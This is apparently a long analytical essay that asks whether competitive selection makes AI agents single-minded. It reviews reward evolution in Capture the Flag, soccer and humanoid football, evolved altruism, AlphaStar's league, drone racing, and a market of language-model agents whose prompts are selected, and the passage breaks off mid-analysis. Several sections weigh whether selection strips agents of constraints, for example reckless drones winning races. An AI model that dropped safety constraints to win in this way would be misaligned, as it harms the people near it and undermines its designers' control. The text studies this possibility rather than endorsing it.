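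The discount factor probably contributed to the failure. It stayed at 0.99 throughout, and agents acted 15 times per second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third of its full value. At the start of a five-minute game, the final result counted for 0.99^4500 of its value, or about 2 parts in 10^20. Such an agent has practically no reason to try to influence the result until the last half minute. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how a more farsighted agent would do if rewarded only for winning.

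Comparing two other versions isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Both used PBT and the same network, but one used Quake's standard points as rewards and the other used evolved reward weights. The full FTW agent added a network with a fast and a slow part, which helped it plan and remember. One test put pairs of trained agents on unfamiliar maps without opponents, where they only had to fetch flags.

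| Agent | Flags per match without opponents |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| PBT, Quake's points | 14 |
| PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | 37 |

Evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. Part of this may come from the longer list of events, since Quake's points give zero for seven of the 13 events. A full FTW agent trained only on fetching, and rewarded only for picking up and capturing flags, scored 44 per match. The ordinary FTW agents did about five sixths as well as this specialist, even though the game no longer included most of what they had trained for, such as tagging and defense. This is mild evidence for the fourth sign, consistency in new situations, though a simple habit of carrying flags home would produce the same result.

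### How the weights moved

The preprint plots three of the 13 weights over training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both roughly doubled.

Early in training, agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped later. Toward the end, they defended their home base more often, when the penalty for enemy captures had grown.

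Of the three changes, only the larger penalty for enemy captures clearly fits the forecast that competition produces single-minded agents. Captures decide matches, so a larger penalty brings the reward closer to the selection criterion. The smaller reward for picking up a flag also fits if the weight on captures did not also fall, because a pick-up is only a step toward a capture. Tagging is also only a means to winning, yet its weight doubled. An agent's horizon of a few seconds is too short to credit a tag with preventing a capture half a minute later, so the agent benefits from a separate reward for the tag.

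A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the horizon. Suppose picking up the flag earns a reward of 1, capturing it earns 4, and the run home takes ten seconds, or 150 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coming capture is worth 4 × 0.99^150, or about 0.9, when the agent picks up the flag, so the pick-up reward makes up more than half of the maneuver's total value. With a discount factor of 0.999, the capture is worth about 3.4, and the pick-up reward makes up less than a quarter. Because Jaderberg and colleagues held the discount factor fixed, selection could compensate for a short horizon only by rewarding more intermediate steps.

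The doubling of two of the 13 weights is weaker evidence of selection than it looks, because chance may also have moved the weights. Training lasted about 450,000 games per agent, and 1,000 games had to pass after each copy, so a line of descent could include at most about 450 copies. Each weight had a 5 percent chance of changing at each copy, so it would change about 22 times over 450 copies. Without selection, that many random changes would at least double a weight about one time in seven. A neutral condition like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market could rule out such drift, but Jaderberg and colleagues do not report one. The changes do make sense in terms of the game, and actual lines of descent probably included fewer copies than the limit allows, which leaves less room for chance.

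### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) removed the most important of these limits in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* by letting the discount factor evolve too. Their agents play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulation. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and acts 20 times per second. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

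The population had 32 agents, with four rewards each:

- a reward for scoring;
- a penalty for conceding;
- a reward for moving toward the ball;
- a reward when the ball moves toward the opponents' goal.

In the most elaborate version, each reward had its own weight and discount factor, both of which evolved. In principle, an agent could optimize for scoring goals over a long horizon and for running to the ball over only the next second.

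Selection was more sensitive than in Capture the Flag. An agent copied a randomly chosen rival if its expected win rate against that rival fell below 47 percent, which takes a rating gap of only 21 points. It copied the rival's entire network but had only a 50 percent chance of copying each setting, and each setting had a 10 percent chance of changing by 20 percent. As a result, many rewards ended up paired with a network that had learned from different ones, whereas in Capture the Flag a reward was always copied with the network it had helped to train. This made it harder for a useless reward to spread just because it belonged to a good player.

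Liu and colleagues found that the reward for moving toward the ball quickly lost relative weight, and its horizon became short once the agents had learned basic movement. The horizons for scoring, conceding and moving the ball toward the goal lengthened. In simpler versions with a single discount factor, that factor also rose over training. The penalty for conceding first fell toward zero, leaving scoring with much more weight than conceding, and then recovered late in training.

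The agents' play changed in parallel. At first they moved toward the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. Later they spread out across the pitch, and passes of more than ten meters became as common as interceptions over the same distance. In one test, an agent had the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate on the left or the right. An early snapshot of the agent completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. A much later snapshot completed 76 and 56.

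These results come closest to matching the forecast of single-minded agents. An incidental reward faded, and the rewards tied to goals came to cover a longer stretch of the match, consistent with the first two signs. The second sign calls for some caution because a match lasts at most 900 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal at the very end of a full-length match is worth about 0.01 percent of its face value at the start, compared with 41 percent at 0.999. Raising the discount factor within this range lets the agent account for rewards across one whole match, but nothing in the game rewards looking further ahead.

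Only one of the two shaping rewards faded. The other, for moving the ball toward the goal, persisted and acquired a longer horizon. Agents that were only rewarded for scoring and penalized for conceding did learn to play, unlike the win-only agents in Capture the Flag. But they came last in a tournament among the best teams from five populations after 50 billion steps of training. The team just above them had the same kind of network plus the two shaping rewards, so having rewards for the outcome alone was still a disadvantage.

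Agents with a separate horizon for each reward learned faster, and a team of them won the tournament, but they eventually did worse than similar agents with a single horizon against a fixed set of outside opponents. Such reversals happen in this game because some teams form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Liu and colleagues repeated one simpler experiment three times to see which trends were reliable. They name two settings that evolved consistently, the entropy cost and the learning rate of the network that predicts future rewards. Neither is a reward weight. The trends in the rewards make sense and match the change in play, but have less support from repeated runs.

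### Motives that depend on the moment

Each soccer agent also learns a *value function*, a running prediction of how much reward is still to come. Because the rewards have separate channels, Liu and colleagues could see which contributed most to the prediction at each point in a match. The two shaping rewards dominated early in a match, but scoring and conceding contributed more once one team had a clear advantage.

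An agent that chases the ball in open play and tries to score near the goal could be shard-like, with separate motives active in different situations, but it could also be maximizing one fixed weighted sum of rewards. With discounting, a goal contributes much more to that sum when it is two seconds away than when it is probably half a minute away, so the agent's preferences need not change for its behavior to change. This shift in behavior therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks a single objective. To show that, one would have to find two situations in which its choices imply different trade-offs between the same rewards, after allowing for discounting.

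### Extra rewards in humanoid football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) gave each player a human-shaped body with 56 joint movements to control. The agents first learned to move by imitating motion recordings of human footballers. They then practiced four drills, such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two in populations of 16. As in the earlier soccer study, PBT adjusted the weight and discount factor of every reward. It also adjusted how closely the agents kept to the behavior they had learned in the drills.

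Four versions of the training, with three separate populations each, show what happens when agents have fewer or more motives:

- Agents with rewards only for scoring and conceding did very poorly. They learned to score, but they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall.
- Agents with two additional rewards, for moving toward the ball and for sending it toward the goal, played best.
- Agents with these rewards but without the drills developed bad habits, such as rolling across the pitch or falling on the ball and hitting it with their hands.
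- Agents with the drills and two further rewards for teamwork played reasonably well, but generally worse than those without them.

One teamwork reward was for kicking the ball toward a teammate, and the other was for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Both conflicted with the aim of scoring, and the ball moved toward the opponents' goal about 30 percent more slowly than under the best scheme.

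Selection could have repaired this by shrinking the weights of the two teamwork rewards to almost nothing early on, which would have given the agents nearly the same rewards as the best group. Liu and colleagues think PBT struggled with the larger number of settings, perhaps because the population was so small. Each new reward adds a weight and a discount factor that selection has to tune, and a match result reflects only how well the whole combination did. An agent with a harmful teamwork reward might still win because it had a good learning rate. Alternatively, selection may have reduced the weights, but only after the agents had formed habits that were hard to undo.

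Agents' extra motives can survive competition if they rarely do harm. Here, even motives that did measurable harm apparently survived, because selection among 16 agents was too imprecise to remove them. A larger population or a longer contest might have removed them. Even in the best group, the reward for moving toward the ball dominated the agents' value function overall, although the match result alone determined their fitness.

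Agents learned teamwork without any reward for it. Early in training, both players on a team ran for the ball, and moving the ball changed an agent's behavior 40 times as much as moving its teammate. By the end, the ball had less than five times as much influence as the teammate. One player usually went for the ball while the other moved into position, and about 40 percent of passes traveled more than ten meters. The early agents were in a sense more single-minded, but fixating on one object is a poor way to pursue a goal over a long horizon. Competition made the agents better at winning by making them respond to more than just the ball.

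### Evolved altruism

In all of these games, what helps an agent's team win also helps the agent spread. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied games in which behavior that helps the group can make an agent less likely to spread. Five players at a time, from a population of 50, collect apples on a grid. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking everything quickly leaves fewer for the whole group. Each player does best if the others clean or hold back while it keeps picking.

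Each agent's total reward is what it earns in the game plus an inherited term that depends on how all five players are doing:

u = v · max(0, W·f + b).

Here f lists the players' recent earnings, smoothed so that an apple collected 27 steps ago counts half as much as one collected now. W, v and b are the inherited numbers, which together form a very small neural network. Random changes add or subtract 0.1, so these numbers can change sign, unlike the weights in Capture the Flag. An agent can therefore evolve to be rewarded for other players' success, penalized for it, or unaffected by it.

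Wang and colleagues varied how selection acted on this network. The results differed sharply:

| Who plays together | What selection scores the inherited reward by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | No inherited reward | Almost no apples in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random players | The agent's own earnings | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | The agent's own earnings | Very high earnings in both games |
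| Random players, all with the same reward network | The whole group's earnings | Very high earnings in both games |

When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, selection favored selfish networks, and the inherited reward helped little. Matching players by their recent level of cooperation solved the problem, because an agent that cleaned the river then met others that did the same. Matching didn't help agents that had no inherited reward. In the last arrangement, reward networks formed a population of their own. All five players in a game used the same reward network, and its selection depended on the group's total earnings. Individual earnings still determined which of the networks that chose the agents' actions were copied.

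The successful rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents apparently only needed to find other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, the two elements of v became large and had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that also discouraged others from taking too much. Because partners were random, there was little selection on how an agent weighed any particular co-player, so some of the inherited numbers evolved to arbitrary values.

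These agents ended up with broader motives than they started with, but this does not necessarily contradict the forecast. The last arrangement selected reward networks by the group's earnings, and a reward that includes other players' earnings is closer to that criterion than a purely selfish one. An agent that consistently maximized the total number of apples would be both altruistic and single-minded. The experiment therefore shows that selection on groups and selection on individuals favor different goals, but not whether either kind of selection favors having only one goal.

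The experiment also has some bearing on the third sign, since leaving apples on the tree is a constraint that requires a player to give something up. Restraint hardly developed when selection scored rewards by individual earnings and partners were random, but it became common when selection scored them by group earnings. Because the agents had no restraint to begin with, the experiment tests whether selection can build such a constraint, not how quickly competition would weaken one that agents already had.

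### Goals or training settings?

Selection in these populations may have changed either what the agents were after or how they were taught. DeepMind (2019) gave the first description in a post about the Capture the Flag agents, writing that learned rewards allow agents to "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". Wang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one can think of reward weights as simply more training hyperparameters. On that view, selection changed the teaching, much as a driving instructor stops commenting on gear changes once the student can do them.

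In the 2019 soccer study, the penalty for conceding fell almost to zero, which suggests that the evolved rewards followed a timetable for learning. The first goal ends the match, and the rating system treats a win and a loss as equally far from a draw, so scoring and conceding matter equally to an agent's fitness throughout training. If selection had steadily brought the rewards into line with the match result, the penalty would not have fallen so far. Agents that could barely kick first learned to score, and defending became worth learning once opponents could score reliably.

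The same explanation applies to the reward for picking up the flag. Every capture requires a pick-up throughout training, but agents that already bring flags home no longer need a separate reward for that step. The agents' stage of learning may also partly explain the longer horizons in soccer, because rewards are easier to predict over a short horizon, and an agent with better predictions can use a longer one. PBT adjusted the learning rate and the entropy cost along with the rewards, and both also fell as the agents improved.

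The match between rewards and behavior somewhat supports DeepMind's description. Agents defended their base more when the penalty for enemy captures had grown, and chased the ball less when the reward for doing so had shrunk. But the same match would be expected under the other description, since a good lesson also changes behavior. A better test would be to train a new agent from scratch on the final reward weights. If those weights mainly suit a skilled learner, the new agent should learn slowly or get stuck, as agents rewarded only for goals did in humanoid football. If it learned well and came to play in the same style, the weights would look more like a stable description of what the agents pursue. Neither Jaderberg and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

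The altruistic rewards are harder to dismiss as teaching aids. A player that cleans the river gives up apples it could have picked, however skilled it is. A perfect learner rewarded only for its own apples would leave as much of the cleaning as possible to the others, but with the evolved reward it would clean more. This suggests classifying a reward in any of these studies as a teaching aid if a sufficiently capable agent would behave the same without it, and as part of the agent's goal otherwise.

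By this standard, the reward for running toward the ball is a teaching aid, because an agent that understood soccer would run for the ball whenever that helped its team win. The decline of this reward in the soccer population fits the limited form of the previous section's forecast, that capable agents need fewer rewards besides the selection criterion. But it is weak evidence that competition removes values that conflict with winning, because the soccer agents had no such values. In humanoid football, where the teamwork rewards did conflict with scoring, selection did not remove the conflict.

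## League self-play in StarCraft II

Agents that train against each other can keep beating their earlier versions without getting any stronger overall. The simulated soccer players show how. For their 2019 study, Liu and colleagues needed fixed opponents to measure progress against, so they took ten teams from different training schemes and collected a million matches between them. Three of the teams, A, B and C, formed a circle:

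- A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1 percent of its matches against C.
- C won or drew 65.3 percent of its matches against A.

Contests like these are *non-transitive*, so no ranking can predict every result. The Elo ratings rank B first and A fifth, which would mean B beats A 62 percent of the time.

The circle may be a little weaker than it looks, because draws are counted as successes. B won 40.3 percent of its matches against A, so if more than 19.4 percent of their matches were draws, B won more often than A did. But Liu and colleagues picked the three teams by Nash averaging, which finds the mixture of teams that is hardest to beat. The method gave weight to all three, whereas it would have given all the weight to one team if that team had beaten both of the others.

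In plain *self-play*, an agent trains only against its own latest version. Suppose it starts out playing like team A. It learns C's style, which beats A's. Its opponent then plays like C too, so the agent learns B's style to beat it. After a third round the agent is playing like A again, even though every version beat the one before it.

If what wins depends on who else is playing, the pressure on an agent can keep changing direction. That is a problem for the forecast that competition produces single-minded agents, which depends on competition pushing in a steady direction.

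### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game with many such circles. Two players each gather resources and build a base and an army, and a player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Players choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and see only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step.

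*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game. The agents first learned to imitate people by training on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. They then entered a *league*, a growing pool of opponents. From time to time the league saved a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, which other agents could face for the rest of training.

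The league has three kinds of agent. *Main agents* train to beat everyone. *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and *league exploiters* look for weaknesses that all the saved players share.

| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
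| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with earlier copies of them as easier practice | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| League exploiter | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every save |

The resets return exploiters to human-like play, which makes them more likely to find different weaknesses. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, and may rely on one surprise attack that works against the current main agents but loses to anyone who expects it. Once the main agents have learned to stop that attack, the exploiter is no longer needed.

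### Choosing whom to play

An agent could train against all saved players equally often, a method called fictitious self-play. This prevents the simple circle above, but it wastes most games on old players that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced *prioritized fictitious self-play*, in which agent A meets saved player B with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p.

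The sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest ones. If p = 2 and A beats three saved players 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. A never plays an opponent it always beats.

A beginner would learn little from opponents that almost always beat it. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors even matches. With this weighting, the same three players get 18, 50 and 32 percent of the games.

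The first rule also changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose there are 100 saved players, and A beats 99 of them 95 percent of the time but the last one only 10 percent of the time. With equal sampling, A meets that last player in 1 game out of 100 and wins 94 percent of its games overall without improving against it. With p = 2, A meets that player in about 77 games out of 100. Training then improves A's worst result more than its average, which makes A harder to exploit.

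### Scale and strength

DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. The three main agents then played anonymously against people on the game's official server, with a limited camera view and a cap of 22 actions per five seconds. They reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The networks that had only imitated people had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of ranked players.

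The opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so these games don't measure how it would do against someone who studied it and played it repeatedly. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs have also turned out to have serious weaknesses.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributed in shorter experiments with Protoss agents on a single map. These ran for 10 billion steps, while an agent in the full league processed about 190 billion at the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second. Some of the differences might therefore shrink or grow with more training.

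In a league of only main agents, they reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues use an Elo formula with e in place of the usual 10, so the 284-point lead of the last group over the first means winning about 67 percent of games between them.

The choice of opponents mattered too, though the rating hides part of the effect:

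| Opponents of the main agent | Rating | Lowest win rate against any earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| All saved players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Saved players by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 rating points of the best method, but its lowest win rate against any of its earlier versions averaged only 46 percent over training. Selection based only on rating would barely distinguish between the agents these two methods produced.

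### Staying close to human play

The largest effect in these experiments came from human data.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without further training | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

An agent trained without human data did worse than the easiest built-in computer opponent, which scored 418. The win-only agent in Capture the Flag also failed, but its short horizon probably contributed. AlphaStar's reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so the result counts in full from the first second. This long horizon was evidently not enough for an agent that didn't know how to play. Agents got the missing guidance from shaping rewards in Capture the Flag and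 from human games in StarCraft.

The penalty in the fourth row uses KL divergence to measure how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the network that imitates people. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The agent can still depart from human play, but it gains from doing so only if this wins enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

The reward in the last row depends on a strategy that the training program draws from a human recording before a game. The strategy consists of the first 20 buildings and units that the person built, in order, and a list of everything that appeared during the game. The main agent earns one extra reward for matching the sequence and another for matching the list. The program counts the changes needed to turn the agent's sequence into the person's, and the entries that differ between their lists. Each of these rewards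 is active only a quarter of the time. When AlphaStar played against people, it received no strategy and could choose its own.

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why agents need this help. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. The agent never gets the practice that might have shown air units to be better. The penalty and the reward keep the agent using such alternatives long enough to become good at them.

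### Is playing to win enough?

DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) gives the league's key insight as "playing to win is insufficient". It compares exploiters to friends who help a player practice by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. Read this way, the result counts against the forecast of single-minded agents. The best player came from a population with mixed objectives, under constraints taken from people, and removing either the mix of objectives or the constraints made it weaker.

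Vinyals and colleagues write that the three kinds of agent differ only in their opponents, when the league saves them and how likely they are to be reset. A main exploiter trains to beat the main agents as often as it can. DeepMind included it to help them improve, but its reward does not include that goal, so it does not share the goal as a friend would. The gain from 1,540 to 1,824 therefore came from better opponents, and is little evidence about whether an agent does better with several goals of its own.

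The main agents pursued victory because DeepMind built that into their reward. Competition could not have narrowed the reward to winning, the selected outcome, because winning was its central part from the start and the designers kept control of the other parts. Competition also could not have lengthened the agents' horizon, which already covered the whole game. The first two signs of single-minded pursuit therefore could not appear in this league, regardless of what competition favors.

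The league also involved little selection in Lewontin's sense. Unlike the agents in population-based training, AlphaStar's main agents stayed in the league for all 44 days and changed by learning. The closest thing to selection was the choice of opponents, since a main agent stopped playing against saved players it always beat.

The human-derived constraints are better evidence for mixed objectives. Starting training from an imitation agent raised the rating only 84 points above imitation alone, while keeping the penalty for departing from human play throughout training added another 380. This also fits the view that the penalty only helps agents explore, since they have to keep exploring throughout training. The published ablations don't include a run that dropped the penalty near the end, which could separate the two explanations. If the agent then improved or stayed the same, the penalty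 would have been a temporary aid to learning.

The penalty still belongs partly to the goal under the previous section's test, because even a perfect player would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to avoid it. It also seems to have affected how the finished agents play. AlphaStar's interface lets it select scattered groups of units more flexibly than a person can and aim more precisely at places outside the camera view. Vinyals and colleagues report that it does not seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to its human-like starting point and training. This restraint appears to have survived competition, but the training program enforced the penalty at every step, and no agent could gain an advantage by inheriting a weaker one.

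AlphaStar unexpectedly performed better with a tighter limit on how often it could act. Doubling the limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may focus on precise control of individual units and learn fewer strategies. If so, restricting what an agent can do can make it better at its goal within a given amount of training. With enough training, an unrestricted agent should do at least as well, since it can choose to act less often.

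### Many strategies, one goal

DeepMind's January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, describes an earlier league that played only Protoss. Its agents at first favored quick attacks with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, which are risky because they leave the attacker at a disadvantage if they fail. The agents abandoned these attacks as training went on. Later agents built up their economy with extra workers, or sacrificed two valuable flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy.

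The quick attacks probably disappeared because opponents learned to stop them. Later agents invested first and attacked afterwards, but that doesn't mean they had a longer horizon. An agent that attacks in the third minute because that wins the game is pursuing victory as consistently as one that waits until the tenth. A population's strategies, meaning its ways of winning, can change while its goals stay the same.

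Two agents with different goals may play identically for a long time. For example, one agent might aim only to win, while another also gets reward for aircraft. Both build large air fleets as long as fleets beat their current opponents. When opponents start shooting the fleets down, the first agent switches to tanks, but the second keeps building aircraft and loses more games.

In the January league, DeepMind gave each agent its own learning objective, which could include "internal motivations" such as building more of a particular unit. These objectives changed during training, and the changes could have shown which motives competition favors, but DeepMind's post doesn't report them. The final league had only the three fixed roles, and its diversity came from the exploiters and the sampled human strategies. The two versions of AlphaStar also differed in their interfaces, maps and races,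 so comparing their strength can't show whether the extra motives helped.

Competition alone didn't preserve strategic diversity. Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league with much less computing power (*TStarBot-X*, 2020). Their league processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and had one main agent, which played Zerg. In several repetitions, this agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a few types of unit.

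Han and colleagues blame insufficient exploration. They restored variety by training separate starting networks on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and using those networks as exploiters. Other new exploiters continued the training of earlier ones instead of starting over. The main agent also got help from hand-written rules about which units counter which. After 57 days, the resulting agents beat two Grandmaster players, one 7–0 and the other 4–1.

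The agents that converged on one early attack had gotten stuck. With more varied opponents, the same training method produced stronger agents that could do more things, so the earlier agents' narrowness was not a sign that competition had made them superior by making them relentless and single-minded.

### Fewer circles near the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that strategies often beat each other in circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but that in the games people enjoy, these circles shrink as skill increases. If they didn't, competition would never settle on a direction. The paper pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in circles. The top is widest in the middle because there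 are many ways to be mediocre, but few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

The argument includes a proof that the middle is enormously wide. Suppose two players use opening moves that don't decide the game to spell out a code number. Each reads the other's number, looks up the pair in a table, and then plays to win or lose as the table specifies. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, then any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies is possible, including a single circle containing all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would want to play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues use the construction only to show how many strategies can exist below expert level.

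"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests the rest of its account on players sampled from real games. For small board games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, the researchers generated about 1,000 players per game using search programs of different strengths. They then found the mixture of players that is hardest to beat, set its members aside as the top cluster, and repeated the procedure on the remaining players. The clusters were largest at middling skill and became smaller toward the lowest and highest skill levels, though the top cluster in 3 × 3 Go still contained several strategies.

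The width of the spinning top determines how large a training population has to be. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a simple learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, but above a certain size, which varied between games, nearly all runs reached the strongest player. In an artificial game made up entirely of such cycles, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

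AlphaStar's league seems to fit. Vinyals and colleagues looked for circles of three players, in which each player beats the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about 3 million circles that included an exploiter and about 200 that consisted only of main agents. There were more exploiters than main agents, but that doesn't explain the difference. If only a quarter of the saved players were main agents, groups of three main agents would make up about 1.6 percent of all groups, yet they account for less than 0.01 percent of the circles. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones instead of forming circles with them.

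Czarnecki and colleagues warn against reading too much into the StarCraft data. They had no control over how the 900 players arose, and each agent had trained to beat its predecessors. The earliest players therefore look as if they were designed to lose, although they were trying to win. The researchers say this training history may have produced the narrow bottom of the spinning top, whereas a fair sample of players who try to win should show only the upper cone. The training history also affects the circles among main agents, because an agent that spends half its games on saved players, with the hardest ones first, will tend to beat older versions even if StarCraft has many circles among experts.

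If the spinning-top picture is right, it partly supports the forecast, because competition between strong agents would push more steadily than competition between weak ones. But this pressure acts on strategies. As the number of good strategies shrinks, agents can come to behave alike within the game while their motives, and their behavior outside it, remain as varied as before.

### League training in 2026

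Recent leagues keep AlphaStar's varied opponents but often simplify the rest of its design. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against three sets of opponents. The first is a small league of the agent's strongest earlier versions, in which a new version replaces the lowest-rated member if the new version's rating is higher. The second is a store of other past versions, including weak ones. The third is a set of hand-written players with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time or folding too often.

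The faulty players matter because a league of strong opponents mainly teaches an agent to play safely. In two-player poker, an agent that plays a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, doesn't lose on average, but it doesn't take full advantage of opponents' mistakes either. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards, the new agent won about 1.0 big blind (the standard betting unit) per hand against the faulty players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. The new agent did about as well against faulty players it had never played, and stayed close to break-even against an equilibrium player.

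Much of the gain came from memory. The agent sees a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and when Murgoci and colleagues hid this record, its winnings fell by about half. With the record, the agent plays differently against reckless and timid opponents. Its training rewarded money throughout, though someone who watched only its betting might conclude that it had several personalities with different motives.

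The agents' rewards were more mixed in drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small racing drones in simulation and then flew them against each other and a Swiss champion. A learning drone met its own past versions 75 percent of the time and members of a fixed league of 20 policies the rest of the time. Four of those policies flew as fast as possible and ignored the other drones. The training used no resets, and no exploiters learned alongside the drone.

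The reward at each step adds up four terms:

r = progress − turning − proximity + rank.

The drone earns reward for getting closer to the next gate and for its current place in the race. It loses reward for rotating fast, coming within 20 centimeters of another drone, and crashing. Rank counts for little, so these drones learned to race mainly by flying the course well. In a four-drone race, the leader earns only 0.0075 more per step than the drone in last place, while flying toward the gate at 15 meters per second, about the average speed, earns roughly 0.3.

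League training made the drone-racing policies much safer but slightly slower. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained policies averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, against 4.93 for policies trained alone purely for speed. In a separate test where each policy raced copies of itself, in fields of one to eight drones, the crash rate was 23 percent for the league-trained policies and 78 percent for the speed-only ones. Geles and colleagues say this safety emerged from self-play without explicit safety constraints, which is hard to reconcile with the proximity and crash penalties. The choice of opponents did have a separate effect, as policies that trained only against their own past versions completed fewer of the mixed races and flew slower laps.

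The finishing positions are relevant to the third sign, whether agents drop constraints that put them at a disadvantage. The speed-only policies won the largest share of first places despite their crashes. As Geles and colleagues acknowledge, they might be the better choice if only first place counted, while any scoring that rewards regular finishing favors the careful policies. A process that copied only race winners could therefore start by favoring policies that don't take other drones into account.

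Selection might not keep favoring reckless drones. When four copies of a speed-only policy race each other, they choose the same line and have an 85 percent chance of colliding at the first gate. As reckless drones spread, they would meet each other more often, and a careful drone that stayed out of the way would win more races. The population could end up a mixture of both. Geles and colleagues set the size of the proximity penalty by hand, so their work did not test this. A test would have to let the penalty vary from drone to drone, pass it on to copies, and change what counts as success.

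## Populations of language-model agents under market selection

Language models make it easy to test how selection changes a trait that varies between agents and passes to their copies. A language-model agent's behavior depends largely on its *system prompt*, the written instructions it receives before each task. A program can copy a prompt, another model can rewrite it, and a researcher can read the result. In the simplest experiment of this kind, Pilgrim and colleagues used a simulated market to isolate selection from learning and planning.

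The market has 20 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, they all get the same new arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The first agents' prompts are reworded versions of a two-sentence original, in which the agent is told that it works for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and leaves the market when its balance falls below zero. To replace it, the program picks one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and has the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model is told what the market rewards.

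Two versions of the market pay 100 units per round for any answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fines an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The token market has no fines, but charges 1 unit for every token (word fragment) the agent writes.

### Two payment rules, two populations

If an agent answers correctly with probability a, its expected profit per round in the accuracy market is

100 − 500(1 − a),

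which is zero at a = 0.8. The founders were right 37 percent of the time, so they lost 215 units per round on average. A wrong answer costs 400 units after the payment, so an agent that gets its first three problems wrong is bankrupt.

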